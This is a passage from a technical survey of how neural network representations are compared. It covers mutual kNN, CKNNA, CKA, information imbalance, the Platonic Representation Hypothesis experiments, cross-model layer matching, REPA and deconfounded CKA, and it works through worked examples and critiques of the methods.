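They measured ability with the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), training a simple classifier on each model's representations. A model "solved" a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. They grouped the models by ability and averaged mutual kNN between the models within each group. They used 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes, and set $k$ to 10, so the chance baseline is 0.01.

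Models that solved more VTAB tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. Some of this trend may come from differences in the models' training images rather than in their ability. For example, a small network trained on synthetic textures will probably do badly on VTAB and also represent photographs unusually.

### Language models and vision models on WIT-1024

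The most influential experiment compared language models with vision models. It used 1,024 image-caption pairs from the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset (WIT). Many later studies have reused this evaluation set, called WIT-1024 below. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained in five different ways.

The procedure was as follows:

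1. Take one vector per input at every layer of both models (the class token for images, the average over tokens for captions).
2. Cut off the values in each representation that lie above the 95th percentile, because a few units in transformers have extremely large activations.
3. Scale every vector to length 1, so that the nearest neighbours are the inputs with the highest cosine similarity.
4. Compute mutual kNN with $k = 10$ for every pair of layers, one from each model, and report the highest score.

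The last step is to take the layer maximum, which is the highest score over all pairs of layers. Huh and colleagues used it because they did not know in advance where in the two models agreement might appear. For example, a vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores will exceed a typical one even if the models are unrelated.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured the quality of a language model by how well it predicts text from the web, in bits per byte. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP models, which learn by matching images with captions, had the highest scores. Because CLIP has already learned from language, its high scores are only weak evidence that vision and language models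 converge independently. After further training on image classification alone, CLIP models agreed less with language models.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also tested whether language models that agree more with a vision model do better on language tasks. It added newer language models, such as Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral, and compared each with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with agreement. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low and then rose steeply among the models that agreed most with DINOv2. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better on all of these measures, so the correlations don't show that agreement with vision contributes to reasoning.

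Longer captions also gave higher agreement. Huh and colleagues took a dataset with very detailed descriptions of images and had a language model shorten each description to various lengths. The result fits their idea that shared information limits how high agreement can go.

### Is 0.16 high or low?

The highest agreement in the main comparison was about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance for a single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

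Neither 0.01 nor 1 is a good reference point for these scores, because taking the maximum over layers raises the score of unrelated models above 0.01, and incomplete captions keep even ideal models below 1. Readers also have to check which formula a score comes from. In the appendix, a table describes mutual kNN as intersection over union, but the formula divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$. Two lists of ten with 1.6 neighbours in common score 0.16 under the formula, but their intersection over union is only about 0.09 because their union is 18.4.

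Low scores can still be useful for ranking models. Huh and colleagues had named robotics as a field without comparable convergence. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared what robot models represent about a scene with the movements recorded in it, using a variant of CKNNA with $k = 10$ on 6,000 recordings. For movements of seven time steps, the scores of 12 models ranged only from 0.017 to 0.036, but their correlation with the models' success rates was 0.72. Over ten different lengths of movement, the correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.72. With only 12 models, the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.91).

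In 2026, Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the scores of vision and language models against chance.

### From CKA to CKNNA

Huh and colleagues also introduced centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), a score that connects CKA with mutual kNN. One can derive CKNNA from CKA in three steps, starting from CKA's numerator, $\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}$, which sums the products of matching entries in the two centred kernel matrices.

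The first step is to define a mask $\alpha$ that selects which pairs of inputs count. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both representations, and 0 otherwise. An input is never its own neighbour, so $\alpha_{ii} = 0$.

The second step is to add up the products for those pairs only:

$$\mathrm{Align}(K, L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde K_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}$$

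The third step is to normalise, as in CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\mathrm{Align}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K, K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L, L)}}$$

The mask differs between the three terms. In $\mathrm{Align}(K, K)$, both representations are the same, so all $k$ of an input's neighbours are shared. The denominator therefore covers $nk$ ordered pairs, while the numerator covers only the pairs that are neighbours in both representations, so neighbours that are not shared lower the score.

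If every kept pair counts equally, each product becomes 1. The numerator is then the number of shared neighbours, $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} = nk\,m_k$, where $m_k$ is mutual kNN. Both terms in the denominator become $nk$, so the ratio is $m_k$.

At the other extreme, $k = n - 1$ makes every input a neighbour of every other. Huh and colleagues say that this recovers CKA, but the formula as printed gives a result that is close to CKA but not identical, because the mask still leaves out the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself.

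### CKNNA for the five points

In the five-point example, A places the inputs a to e at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, and B places them at 0, 3, 1, 8 and 20. With $k = 2$, the shared neighbours and their products are:

| Input | Shared neighbours | Products of centred entries |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 360, 254 |
| b | a, c | 360, 106 |
| c | a, b | 254, 106 |
| d | c | 33 |
| e | d | 386 |

The products add up to about 1,860. The corresponding sums are 1,509 for A with itself and 6,726 for B with itself, and their geometric mean is 3,186. CKNNA is therefore 1,860 / 3,186, or about 0.58. Repeating the calculation for other values of $k$ gives:

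| $k$ | Mutual kNN | Chance baseline of mutual kNN | CKNNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

At $k = 2$, CKNNA lies between the single-neighbour overlap of 0.20 and the CKA of 0.92. The distant input e contributes 21% of CKNNA's numerator, compared with 88% of CKA's.

But the mask does not make CKNNA robust to outliers. Moving e in B from 20 to 200 leaves mutual kNN at 0.80 and lowers CKA only to 0.73, while CKNNA falls from 0.58 to about zero. The move raises the average of B so much that input d, which was slightly above the average, is now well below it. The centred entry for d and e in B therefore becomes negative, and so does its product with the matching entry in A. This lowers CKNNA even though d is still the nearest neighbour of e in both representations.

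This happens because CKNNA uses nearness only to choose which pairs count. It weights those pairs by centred inner products, which are large when two inputs lie far from the average in the same direction, not when they lie close to each other. With a thousand inputs, one outlier moves the average much less than in this example, and scaling all vectors to length 1 limits how far any input can be from the average.

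### The formula and the released code

Huh and colleagues released the code for their scores as platonic-rep. Xie and colleagues, who based their score on this code, describe how its CKNNA differs from the published formula.

The formula centres the kernel matrices and then applies the mask, but the code masks the uncentred matrices and then centres them. With $k = 10$ and a thousand inputs, the mask sets at least 99% of the entries to zero, so the centring subtracts little. The score can then depend on the location of the origin, which centring is supposed to prevent. For the five points at $k = 2$, masking first gives 0.53 if the positions are centred beforehand and 0.33 if they are not. Centring the kernel matrices first gives 0.58 in both cases.

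The code also uses the unbiased estimator of HSIC, the one used in debiased CKA, and leaves out the diagonal. At $k = n - 1$ it therefore gives debiased CKA, which is 0.88 for the five points. The estimator's main term multiplies the entry for $i$ and $j$ in one matrix by the entry for $j$ and $i$ in the other. The mask is not symmetric, so a pair contributes to this term only if each input is on the other's list of shared neighbours. In the example, c is a shared neighbour of d but not the reverse, so the pair drops out of the main term, whereas the printed formula counts it once.

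If the vectors have length 1 and the cosine similarities of near neighbours are all about equal, the code roughly counts the shared neighbours that appear in each other's neighbour lists. The result can fall outside 0 to 1, as Xie and colleagues point out for their version.

The printed formula subtracts only the row means from each kernel matrix instead of centring it fully. This simplification makes no difference if one centres the vectors first.

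Later papers print further versions. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of how much models forget during further training, has the same shared mask in all three terms. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has the masked sum in the numerator but the full HSIC, over all pairs, in the denominator. For the five points, the four versions give quite different results:

| Version | $k = 2$ | $k = 4$ |
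|---|---|---|
| Printed formula, with full centring | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Released code, with positions centred beforehand | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| One shared mask in all terms | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Full HSIC in the denominator | 0.07 | 0.49 |

With one shared mask, neighbours that the two representations do not share have no effect on the score. At $k = 1$, the only shared neighbour is d, which is the nearest neighbour of e in both representations, and this version gives a score of 1 although mutual kNN is below chance. With full HSIC in the denominator, identical representations do not score 1. For example, B compared with itself at $k = 2$ scores 0.09. CKNNA values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same version, and readers cannot always tell from a printed formula which version the researchers ran.

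### Changing the number of neighbours

CKNNA is a neighbour score at small $k$ and comes close to CKA as $k$ grows, so Huh and colleagues used it to examine why CKA had shown so little convergence. They repeated the comparison of language and vision models on WIT-1024 with $k$ from about 1,000 downwards. With large $k$, the trend towards agreement was inconclusive and differed between kinds of vision model. As $k$ shrank, agreement rose more clearly with the quality of the language model across the different kinds of vision model. They concluded that the convergence is mainly local.

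The plot of this result shows the scores for each $k$ after shifting them to a common starting point and dividing them by their standard deviation. This makes each trend and its regularity easier to see, but the plot doesn't show how many more neighbours the better models share. All of the curves come from the same 1,024 pairs.

The choice of $k$ made less difference in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which compares models of molecules and materials. On one dataset, CKNNA rose steadily and substantially with $k$, but the order of the models hardly changed.

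Other researchers soon adopted a small $k$. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), on training image generators, reports CKNNA with $k = 10$ on 10,000 photographs and cites Huh and colleagues' finding about small $k$. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* follows it in using the same $k$ and number of inputs. But ten neighbours are about 1% of the inputs in WIT-1024 and 0.1% of 10,000, so the same $k$ tests agreement at a much finer scale on the larger set. Soares and colleagues note that a neighbour score is poorly defined when distances tie, because the choice of which tied inputs count among the nearest $k$ is then arbitrary.

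### Cycle-kNN and the comparison of scores

Huh and colleagues compared eight scores: mutual kNN, CKNNA, CKA, unbiased CKA, SVCCA and three other nearest-neighbour scores.

Cycle-kNN takes an input's nearest neighbour in A, finds that neighbour's nearest neighbour in B, and checks whether this is the original input. In the five-point example, c passes because its nearest neighbour in A is b, and b's nearest neighbour in B is c. The nearest neighbour of a in A is also b, so a fails. Only c passes, so the score is 1/5. The score depends on more than the agreement between A and B, because nearest neighbours are not always mutual. If A is compared with itself, only a and b pass, and the score is 2/5 instead of 1.

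The other two scores also depend on the order of the neighbours. Edit-kNN counts the changes needed to turn one ordered list of neighbours into the other. LCS-kNN finds the longest sequence of neighbours that appears in the same order in both lists. At $k = 2$, the neighbours of input a are b then c in A, and c then b in B. Mutual kNN is 1 for this input, but LCS-kNN is 1/2. Averaged over all five inputs, mutual kNN is 0.8 and LCS-kNN is 0.5.

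Most of the scores ranked pairs of the 78 vision models similarly, and every rank correlation between scores was statistically significant. The significance alone means little, because 78 models form 3,003 pairs, and with that many pairs even a moderate correlation is significant. The similar rankings are compatible with the weak trend that Huh and colleagues had found with CKA, because a rank correlation ignores the size of differences. CKA can put pairs of models in much the same order as mutual kNN while separating them by much less.

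The scores agreed less with each other in comparisons of language models with vision models. Agreement between the two kinds of model rose with the quality of the language model, but more clearly for some scores, and for some tasks the vision model had learned, than for others.

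## 2023 to 2026: comparing layers within and between models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis led many researchers to give each pair of models a single score. Others have compared networks layer by layer, to find out where a network represents grammar or meaning and whether different networks process inputs in the same stages. Much of this work uses the information imbalance, which is calculated by finding each input's nearest neighbour in one representation, then averaging and scaling the distance ranks of those neighbours in another.

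### A high-dimensional phase in language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared five language models (OPT, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3), each with about seven billion parameters and 32 layers of 4,096 units. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, split them into batches of 10,000, and represented each sequence by its last token's vector.

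They first estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features needed to describe the data around a typical point. In $d$ dimensions, a ball's radius has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/d}$ to take in twice as many points, so they could infer $d$ from the ratio of an input's distances to its $2k$-th and $k$-th neighbours. A ratio of 1.07, for example, implies about ten dimensions.

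The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below the number of units, and it peaked partway through each network. The peak lay roughly between layers 7 and 20 in four of the models and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT. The peak disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the text, and it grew as Pythia trained, so it depends on what the network has learned about language.

The information imbalance linked this peak to a change in what the layers represent. Sequences that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. Layers at the peak also predicted fewer of the later layers. Between models, the imbalance tended to be lowest between layers at each model's peak. There it fell below 0.1, which means an input's nearest neighbour in one model was, on average, among the closest 5% in the other. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also had an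 imbalance below 0.1.

Simple classifiers showed a similar pattern. Around the peak, they could no longer identify a sentence's length, but they came close to their best performance at detecting swapped or out-of-place words. Models with an earlier peak also predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. This correlation is based on 15 combinations of model and text collection but only five models, so it is weaker evidence than 15 independent cases would be.

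Cheng and colleagues also tried neighbourhood overlap, representational similarity analysis and linear CKA. Only CKA gave results they could interpret, and these broadly matched the information imbalance results. Two of the four scores therefore support the claim that models agree most at the peak.

### Translated sentences in DeepSeek-V3

Because all five models were given the same text, some of their agreement may come from shared wording instead of meaning. Acevedo and colleagues removed most of the shared wording by using translations. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, pairs of matching sentences from novels, one in English and the other in one of six other languages. Each language had 1,000 to 3,000 pairs, and each sentence had 40 to 80 tokens. They left out the last two tokens, which were almost always punctuation and would have made unrelated sentences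 look alike.

The imbalance here depends on how close the translations of two neighbouring English sentences are to each other, compared with the other translations. It is low if a layer represents meaning the same way in both languages.

The imbalance was high in the first layers, lowest near the middle of the network, and higher again towards the end, though still lower than at the start. As a control, the researchers shuffled the Spanish translations so that they no longer matched the English sentences. The imbalance was then close to 1 at every layer, so the low values depended on the correct pairing. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had a similar profile, with lower values in the larger models, mainly in the inner layers.

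Hungarian had the same profile as the other languages but a higher imbalance. To see whether this reflected how much Hungarian text the model was trained on, the researchers tested another model, Qwen3-8b, on 12 languages with 1,000 pairs each. The lowest imbalance from English to each language correlated at −0.86 with that language's share of web content when they excluded Chinese, but only −0.56 when they included it. They argue that the estimate of Chinese web content is unrealistically low.

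The way the researchers pooled the tokens also mattered. The table gives the highest neighbourhood overlap between English and Italian at any depth.

| Vector for each sentence | Highest overlap |
|---|---|
| Last token | about 0.1 |
| Last 20 tokens, joined end to end | about 0.2 |
| Last 20 tokens, averaged | about 0.4 |

Agreement measured by information imbalance was also closest for the average over tokens, which suggests that a sentence's meaning is spread over many tokens. Averaging also discards word order, which differs between languages. Studies that use only the last token, such as that of Cheng and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how closely representations agree.

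CKA also peaked in the central layers for the last token and the token average. With the joined tokens, however, it was very high in the first layers, where the other two scores showed little agreement between representations. The researchers suspect an artefact of the high dimension, since joining 20 vectors of 7,168 units gives one of 143,360. If they used standard CKA, a high chance baseline could explain these high values. Computing CKA on the shuffled pairs would test this.

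### Which representation predicts the other

In the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, representations of English sentences predicted those of their translations about as well as the translations predicted the English. Towards the end of the network, English predicted the other language better than the other language predicted English. The same was true to a lesser extent about a fifth of the way through the network, while in the very first layers the other language was the better predictor. The overall pattern was similar for five languages.

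Acevedo and colleagues also gave the same English text to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b and compared layers at the same relative depth. In roughly the first half of the layers, the two models' representations predicted each other equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's representations predicted Llama3-8b's much better than the reverse. They interpret both results to mean that English representations are more informative than those of other languages, and that DeepSeek-V3's are more informative than the smaller model's.

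### Does the better predictor contain more information?

If A contains all the information in B and more, A predicts B better than B predicts A. But the imbalance can also be asymmetric when A and B contain exactly the same information. Suppose A has two independent coordinates, $x$ and $y$, with equal Gaussian spread, and B has the same coordinates but with $y$ shrunk to a millionth of its size. Each can be computed exactly from the other, but with 1,000 inputs, the nearest neighbours in B depend almost entirely on $x$. The imbalance is then about 0.05 from A to B and about 0.56 from B to A. Real layers also have a few directions with far more variance than the rest, so an asymmetry between two layers may come from how evenly each spreads its variance rather than from a difference in information.

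A difference in dimension can have the same effect even when the extra dimensions are useless. If B contains only $x$, A predicts B better than B predicts A, whether $y$ encodes something about the sentence or is random. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, Pythia and OPT had the highest intrinsic dimensions, and they predicted the other models better than those models predicted them. Pythia and OPT had similar dimensions, and the imbalance between them was nearly symmetric. If the imbalance measured information, OPT would contain more of it than Llama 3, although Llama 3 is the newer and more capable model. Differing dimension is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the gap between DeepSeek-V3, whose layers have 7,168 units, and Llama3-8b, whose layers have 4,096.

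Adding noise to Gaussian data does not necessarily make the information imbalance asymmetric. If the data and the noise each have equal spread in every direction, the original and the noisy copy are interchangeable after rescaling, so the imbalance is the same both ways. In Acevedo and colleagues' artificial test, the linear maps also removed or unevenly stretched some directions. Without this, the noise would not have caused an asymmetry. Noise in directions that the other representation lacks does cause an asymmetry, because it acts as extra dimensions.

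Depth is another possible cause. When both representations came from the same model reading the same text, late layers predicted early ones better than the reverse. A network computes each layer from the one before, so all the token vectors of a late layer together can't contain more information about the text than those of an early layer. However, an average over 20 tokens can contain more in a late layer, because attention moves information between positions. Comparing two models at the same relative depth may therefore mix a difference between models with a difference in processing stage. The last layer of DeepSeek-V3 predicted every layer of Llama3-8b better than the reverse, but the last layer of Llama3-8b also predicted the layers in the first half of DeepSeek-V3 better than they predicted it.

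For the languages, the number of tokens could also contribute. Tokenisers usually split English into fewer pieces than other languages, so the last 20 tokens may cover more of an English sentence than of its translation.

Umar and colleagues tested the inference by comparing the direction of the imbalance with classification accuracy. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In some runs they replaced a fraction of the labels with random ones. They computed the imbalance on 2,000 test images.

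The first experiments compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. As width increased, the test error fell, rose around the point where the networks could fit all their training labels, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The information imbalance between the hidden layers of two such networks also fell, rose and fell again. In the widest networks it fell to nearly zero whatever the share of wrong labels, but the test error did not. Two networks can therefore have almost identical neighbours in their hidden layers and still classify badly. The wrong labels mainly affected the ten output values, on which the networks still disagreed.

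In narrow networks, hidden layers trained with some wrong labels predicted those trained with correct labels slightly better than the reverse. For the digits, these networks also had a lower test error, but for CIFAR-10 the error was about the same. In wider networks the asymmetry reversed, and in the widest it almost disappeared.

The researchers also compared networks trained on entirely random labels with networks whose hidden weights were left random. When the networks had 20 or 30 times as many parameters as training examples, and the training set was large, the untrained layer predicted the trained layer better than the reverse, and classifiers built on the untrained layer were more accurate. At a ratio of 5, the imbalance was nearly symmetric, but classifiers built on the untrained layer were more accurate by an even wider margin. The asymmetry therefore did not reliably indicate which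 representation was more useful, or by how much.

### Images and their captions

Acevedo and colleagues also compared language and vision models on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each. They joined each photograph's captions into one description. They took DeepSeek-V3's representations at about 60% of its depth and searched for the best-matching layer of DINOv2 and of image-gpt, which learns to predict the next pixel. For comparison, they ran the same test on the text and image halves of CLIP.

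| Text model and vision model | Lowest imbalance, text to image | Lowest imbalance, image to text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and image-gpt | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The CLIP pair reached about 0.25 and was more symmetric. The researchers conclude that two independently trained models agree more strongly than a pair trained together. This is true from text to image, where 0.10 is well below CLIP's value, but from image to text DINOv2 and DeepSeek-V3 do slightly worse than CLIP. CLIP's text model is also much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, with only 123 million parameters. CLIP's 77-token input limit does not explain its higher imbalance. On descriptions short enough to fit, CLIP still scored 0.18, compared with 0.11 from DeepSeek-V3 to DINOv2.

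An imbalance of 0.10 is compatible with the low neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models. Among a thousand inputs, it means that an input's nearest neighbour by caption ranks 50th by image on average. Many such neighbours would fall outside the top ten and so not count towards mutual kNN.

The layer with the lowest information imbalance depended on how the vision model was trained. With 1,000 pairs of different photographs from the same ImageNet class, DINOv2's imbalance was lowest at its last layer, about 0.35. Image-gpt's was lowest at 42% of its depth, about 0.65, and was back at 0.85 by the end. Predicting the next pixel seems to concentrate meaning in the middle of the network, as predicting the next word does. Comparing only the models' last layers would therefore put image-gpt at a disadvantage.

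### Similar depths, similar neighbours

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) asked whether different language models go through the same sequence of representations. They compared 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 2,048 texts from the web, mostly news. They computed mutual kNN on last-token activations, with $k = 10$, for every pair of layers in every pair of models. The chance baseline is 0.005.

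The first example is a text about a series of ice-climbing events. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours in Llama-3.1-8B's layer 10 were also among the ten nearest in Gemma-2-9B's layer 20. These shared neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours were different, and six of them were also among the ten nearest at layer 40 of the Gemma model. The text's neighbours therefore changed with depth in a similar way in both models.

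The same pattern held more generally. In a grid of scores with one model's layers as rows and another's as columns, the high values lay along the diagonal. Layers therefore matched at similar fractions of total depth, though somewhat unevenly. For example, the early layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched those of Mistral-7B almost one to one, while many of its middle layers matched only a few in the smaller model.

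Wolfram and Schein tested this by comparing the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. Neighbouring layers are similar, so treating every cell of the grid as independent would exaggerate the evidence. They therefore also cut each grid into blocks of 5 × 5 cells and reassembled it from randomly chosen blocks, which preserves similarities between adjacent layers but breaks up the diagonal. The difference was significant for every pair of models, with p-values of at most 0.005, or at most 0.015 with larger blocks.

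This result is less general than it sounds because some of the 24 models are closely related, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The definition of "near the diagonal" is also loose when the models have very different numbers of layers. For models with 80 and 32 layers, 61% of the grid counts as near the diagonal.

Layers can also agree without this shared sequence. With random strings of characters, early and late layers of different models all agreed with one another because they grouped strings that ended in the same characters. The middle layers did not agree, and there was no diagonal. The pattern over all pairs of layers is therefore more informative than one high score, which may come from something as superficial as the last two characters.

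On web text, the models' representations were about equally similar at every depth, whereas Cheng and colleagues found the greatest similarity around the peak in dimension. The two studies used different scores, and Cheng and colleagues used fragments of 20 tokens, much shorter than a typical news article, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) reports a similar rule for vision models. Mahaut and Baroni used the information imbalance on 10,000 photographs to compare DINOv2, image-gpt, a vision transformer classifier and ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier. Layers at similar relative depths generally predicted each other best, except in image-gpt, whose layers all most resembled the early layers of the other models. Image-gpt's layers also had nearly the same neighbours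 as one another, with an imbalance of at most 0.15 between any two layers compared.

The last layers of DINOv2 were the hardest for other models to predict. The imbalance towards them was always above 0.4 and reached 0.92 from an early layer of image-gpt. In the other direction, a late layer of DINOv2 predicted image-gpt with an imbalance of at most 0.6. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that DINOv2 holds more information in its late layers. They have some independent evidence from grouping images by colour warmth, edge density and texture roughness. In early layers, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it, compared with 15% by chance. That share dropped sharply in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2. ConvNeXt does not fit this explanation, because it also discards these features but predicted DINOv2 about as well as DINOv2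 predicted it, with an imbalance of about 0.5 in each direction.

Agreement between designs also depends on the kind of image. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared three vision transformers with one convolutional network, using 5,640 images of each kind. The transformers agreed closely with one another on both textures and objects. Their information imbalance with the convolutional network was about 0.25 for photographs of objects, 0.5 for photographs of textures, and higher for computer-generated textures. The transformers' representations also fitted the judgements of 51 people better than the convolutional network's did. Because the study included only one convolutional network, the difference may be due to that network and not to convolutional designs in general.

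### Removing grammar or meaning

Comparing layers shows where two representations agree, but not which property of the inputs makes them agree. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) investigated this by removing parts of the representation. They built about 2,000 pairs of short English sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. Their score was 1 minus the average information imbalance across the two directions, so 0 means the representations are unrelated and values near 1 mean they agree closely.

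In DeepSeek-V3, pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the last six tokens. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, much as translations had. The researchers isolated grammar by averaging the vectors of other sentences with the same grammatical pattern, and meaning by averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed each sentence vector's component along one of these averages.

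Removing meaning greatly reduced the agreement between paraphrases but hardly affected the agreement between sentences with the same grammar. Removing grammar reduced both, although paraphrases still agreed well above chance. Two further tests used the altered vectors. One measured whether a classifier could identify the grammatical pattern, and the other measured whether a sentence's paraphrase was among its three nearest neighbours.

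| Vectors | Grammatical pattern identified | Paraphrase in the closest three |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning removed | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar removed | 10% | 90% |

Each figure is the best over all layers. In the last row, removing grammar made paraphrases easier to find, even though it lowered the neighbour score. The two results can differ because the neighbour score compares sentences within each set, while the search compares a sentence directly with the paraphrases. Some sentences may have been neighbours partly because they shared a grammatical pattern, and removing it would change those neighbours without making the paraphrases harder to recognise. A lower neighbour score therefore does not prove that the representation has lost meaning.

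### Training a network to agree

Researchers have also tried to increase agreement between models. *Representation Alignment for Generation* introduced the REPA method for diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The work started from a comparison using CKNNA, the hybrid of CKA and mutual kNN, in which SiT, a diffusion transformer trained for 7 million steps, agreed weakly with DINOv2. SiT's score was higher than that of MAE, a vision model that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, but lower than that of MoCo v3, another model trained without labels. Agreement rose with the size of the diffusion model and the length of training.

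This suggested that slow learning of good representations was holding the generator back. REPA therefore gives the generator DINOv2's representation as a target. DINOv2 processes the clean image and produces a vector $y^{[i]}$ for each of $N$ patches. The generator processes a noisy version and produces a vector $h^{[i]}$ for the same patch at one of its early layers. A small additional network $g$ converts $h^{[i]}$ to the format of DINOv2's vectors, and training adds the term

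$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}\big(y^{[i]},\, g(h^{[i]})\big)\right]$$

to the usual loss, multiplied by a constant that sets its weight. This term is smallest when the converted vectors are most similar to DINOv2's. It does not contain CKNNA or any other comparison between images, so CKNNA can serve as a separate check.

CKNNA with DINOv2 rose substantially, and so did image quality. The largest SiT model needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match the quality it had reached after 7 million without alignment, a speed-up of more than 17.5 times. Quality was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. With guidance, a technique that steers each image more strongly towards the requested class, the final FID fell from 2.06 to 1.80. Applying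 guidance during only part of the generation process lowered it to 1.42. Aligning only the first few blocks was enough, and it left the later layers free to model fine detail.

*Representation Alignment for Generation* provides stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training and image quality improved. But the change both raised CKNNA and gave the generator a detailed target for every patch, from a network that had already learned a great deal about images. The experiment therefore shows that training towards DINOv2 helps, but it can't establish that agreement about which images are neighbours is the reason.

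*What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh et al., 2025) compared 27 vision models as targets for REPA. The structure among the patches within an image predicted the quality of the generated images much better than a simple classifier's accuracy at recognising objects from the target's representations, which predicted it poorly. A CKNNA score computed with one vector per image cannot detect this structure, because it compares whole images. REPA-E, a later version of REPA, still used CKNNA as a stand-in for image quality.

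## 2022 to 2026: how the choice of inputs changes the result

A similarity score compares two tables of vectors whose rows are determined by the inputs, so changing the inputs can change the score even when both networks stay the same. In the five-point example, linear CKA is 0.92 for all five inputs but 0.02 for a, b and c alone. A reported similarity of 0.9 between two models is therefore incomplete without the evaluation set. Since 2022, several groups have measured how much the choice of inputs matters.

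### Inputs that already resemble one another

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give an example in which CKA seems to go wrong. They took ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and made two random networks from it by adding heavy noise to every weight. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, linear CKA between the first layers of the two random networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10, although one would expect those two to share most of their low-level features.

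The images cause this. Two photographs with similar pixels usually get similar vectors in an early layer, whatever the weights are. Both kernel matrices then resemble the kernel matrix of the raw images, so they resemble each other. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder. Debiased CKA does not remove its effect, because debiasing corrects only for agreement that remains after the inputs are randomly re-paired, and re-pairing destroys this agreement.

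Cui and colleagues remove the shared part by regression. If $K$ is the kernel matrix of a layer and $K^0$ that of the raw inputs, they find the multiple of $K^0$ that fits $K$ best and subtract it:

$$dK = K - \alpha K^0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They do the same for the other network. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a kernel matrix cannot have, so they set these to zero and rescale the rest before computing CKA. Rotating or uniformly scaling either network's representation still doesn't change the corrected score.

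Apart from the eigenvalue step, this is a partial correlation. Let $c$ be the CKA between the two layers, and let $a$ and $b$ be the CKA of each layer with the raw inputs. For centred matrices, the corrected score is

$$\frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.95. The corrected score is 0.74 if each layer has a CKA of 0.90 with the raw inputs, but only 0.15 if each has a CKA of 0.97 with them. The same high CKA can therefore come mostly from the networks or mostly from the images.

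After the correction, the two random networks scored 0.43, and the original and its retrained version scored 0.72. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all of them did with corrected CKA, compared with either none or 28% with plain CKA, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4% did with either score.

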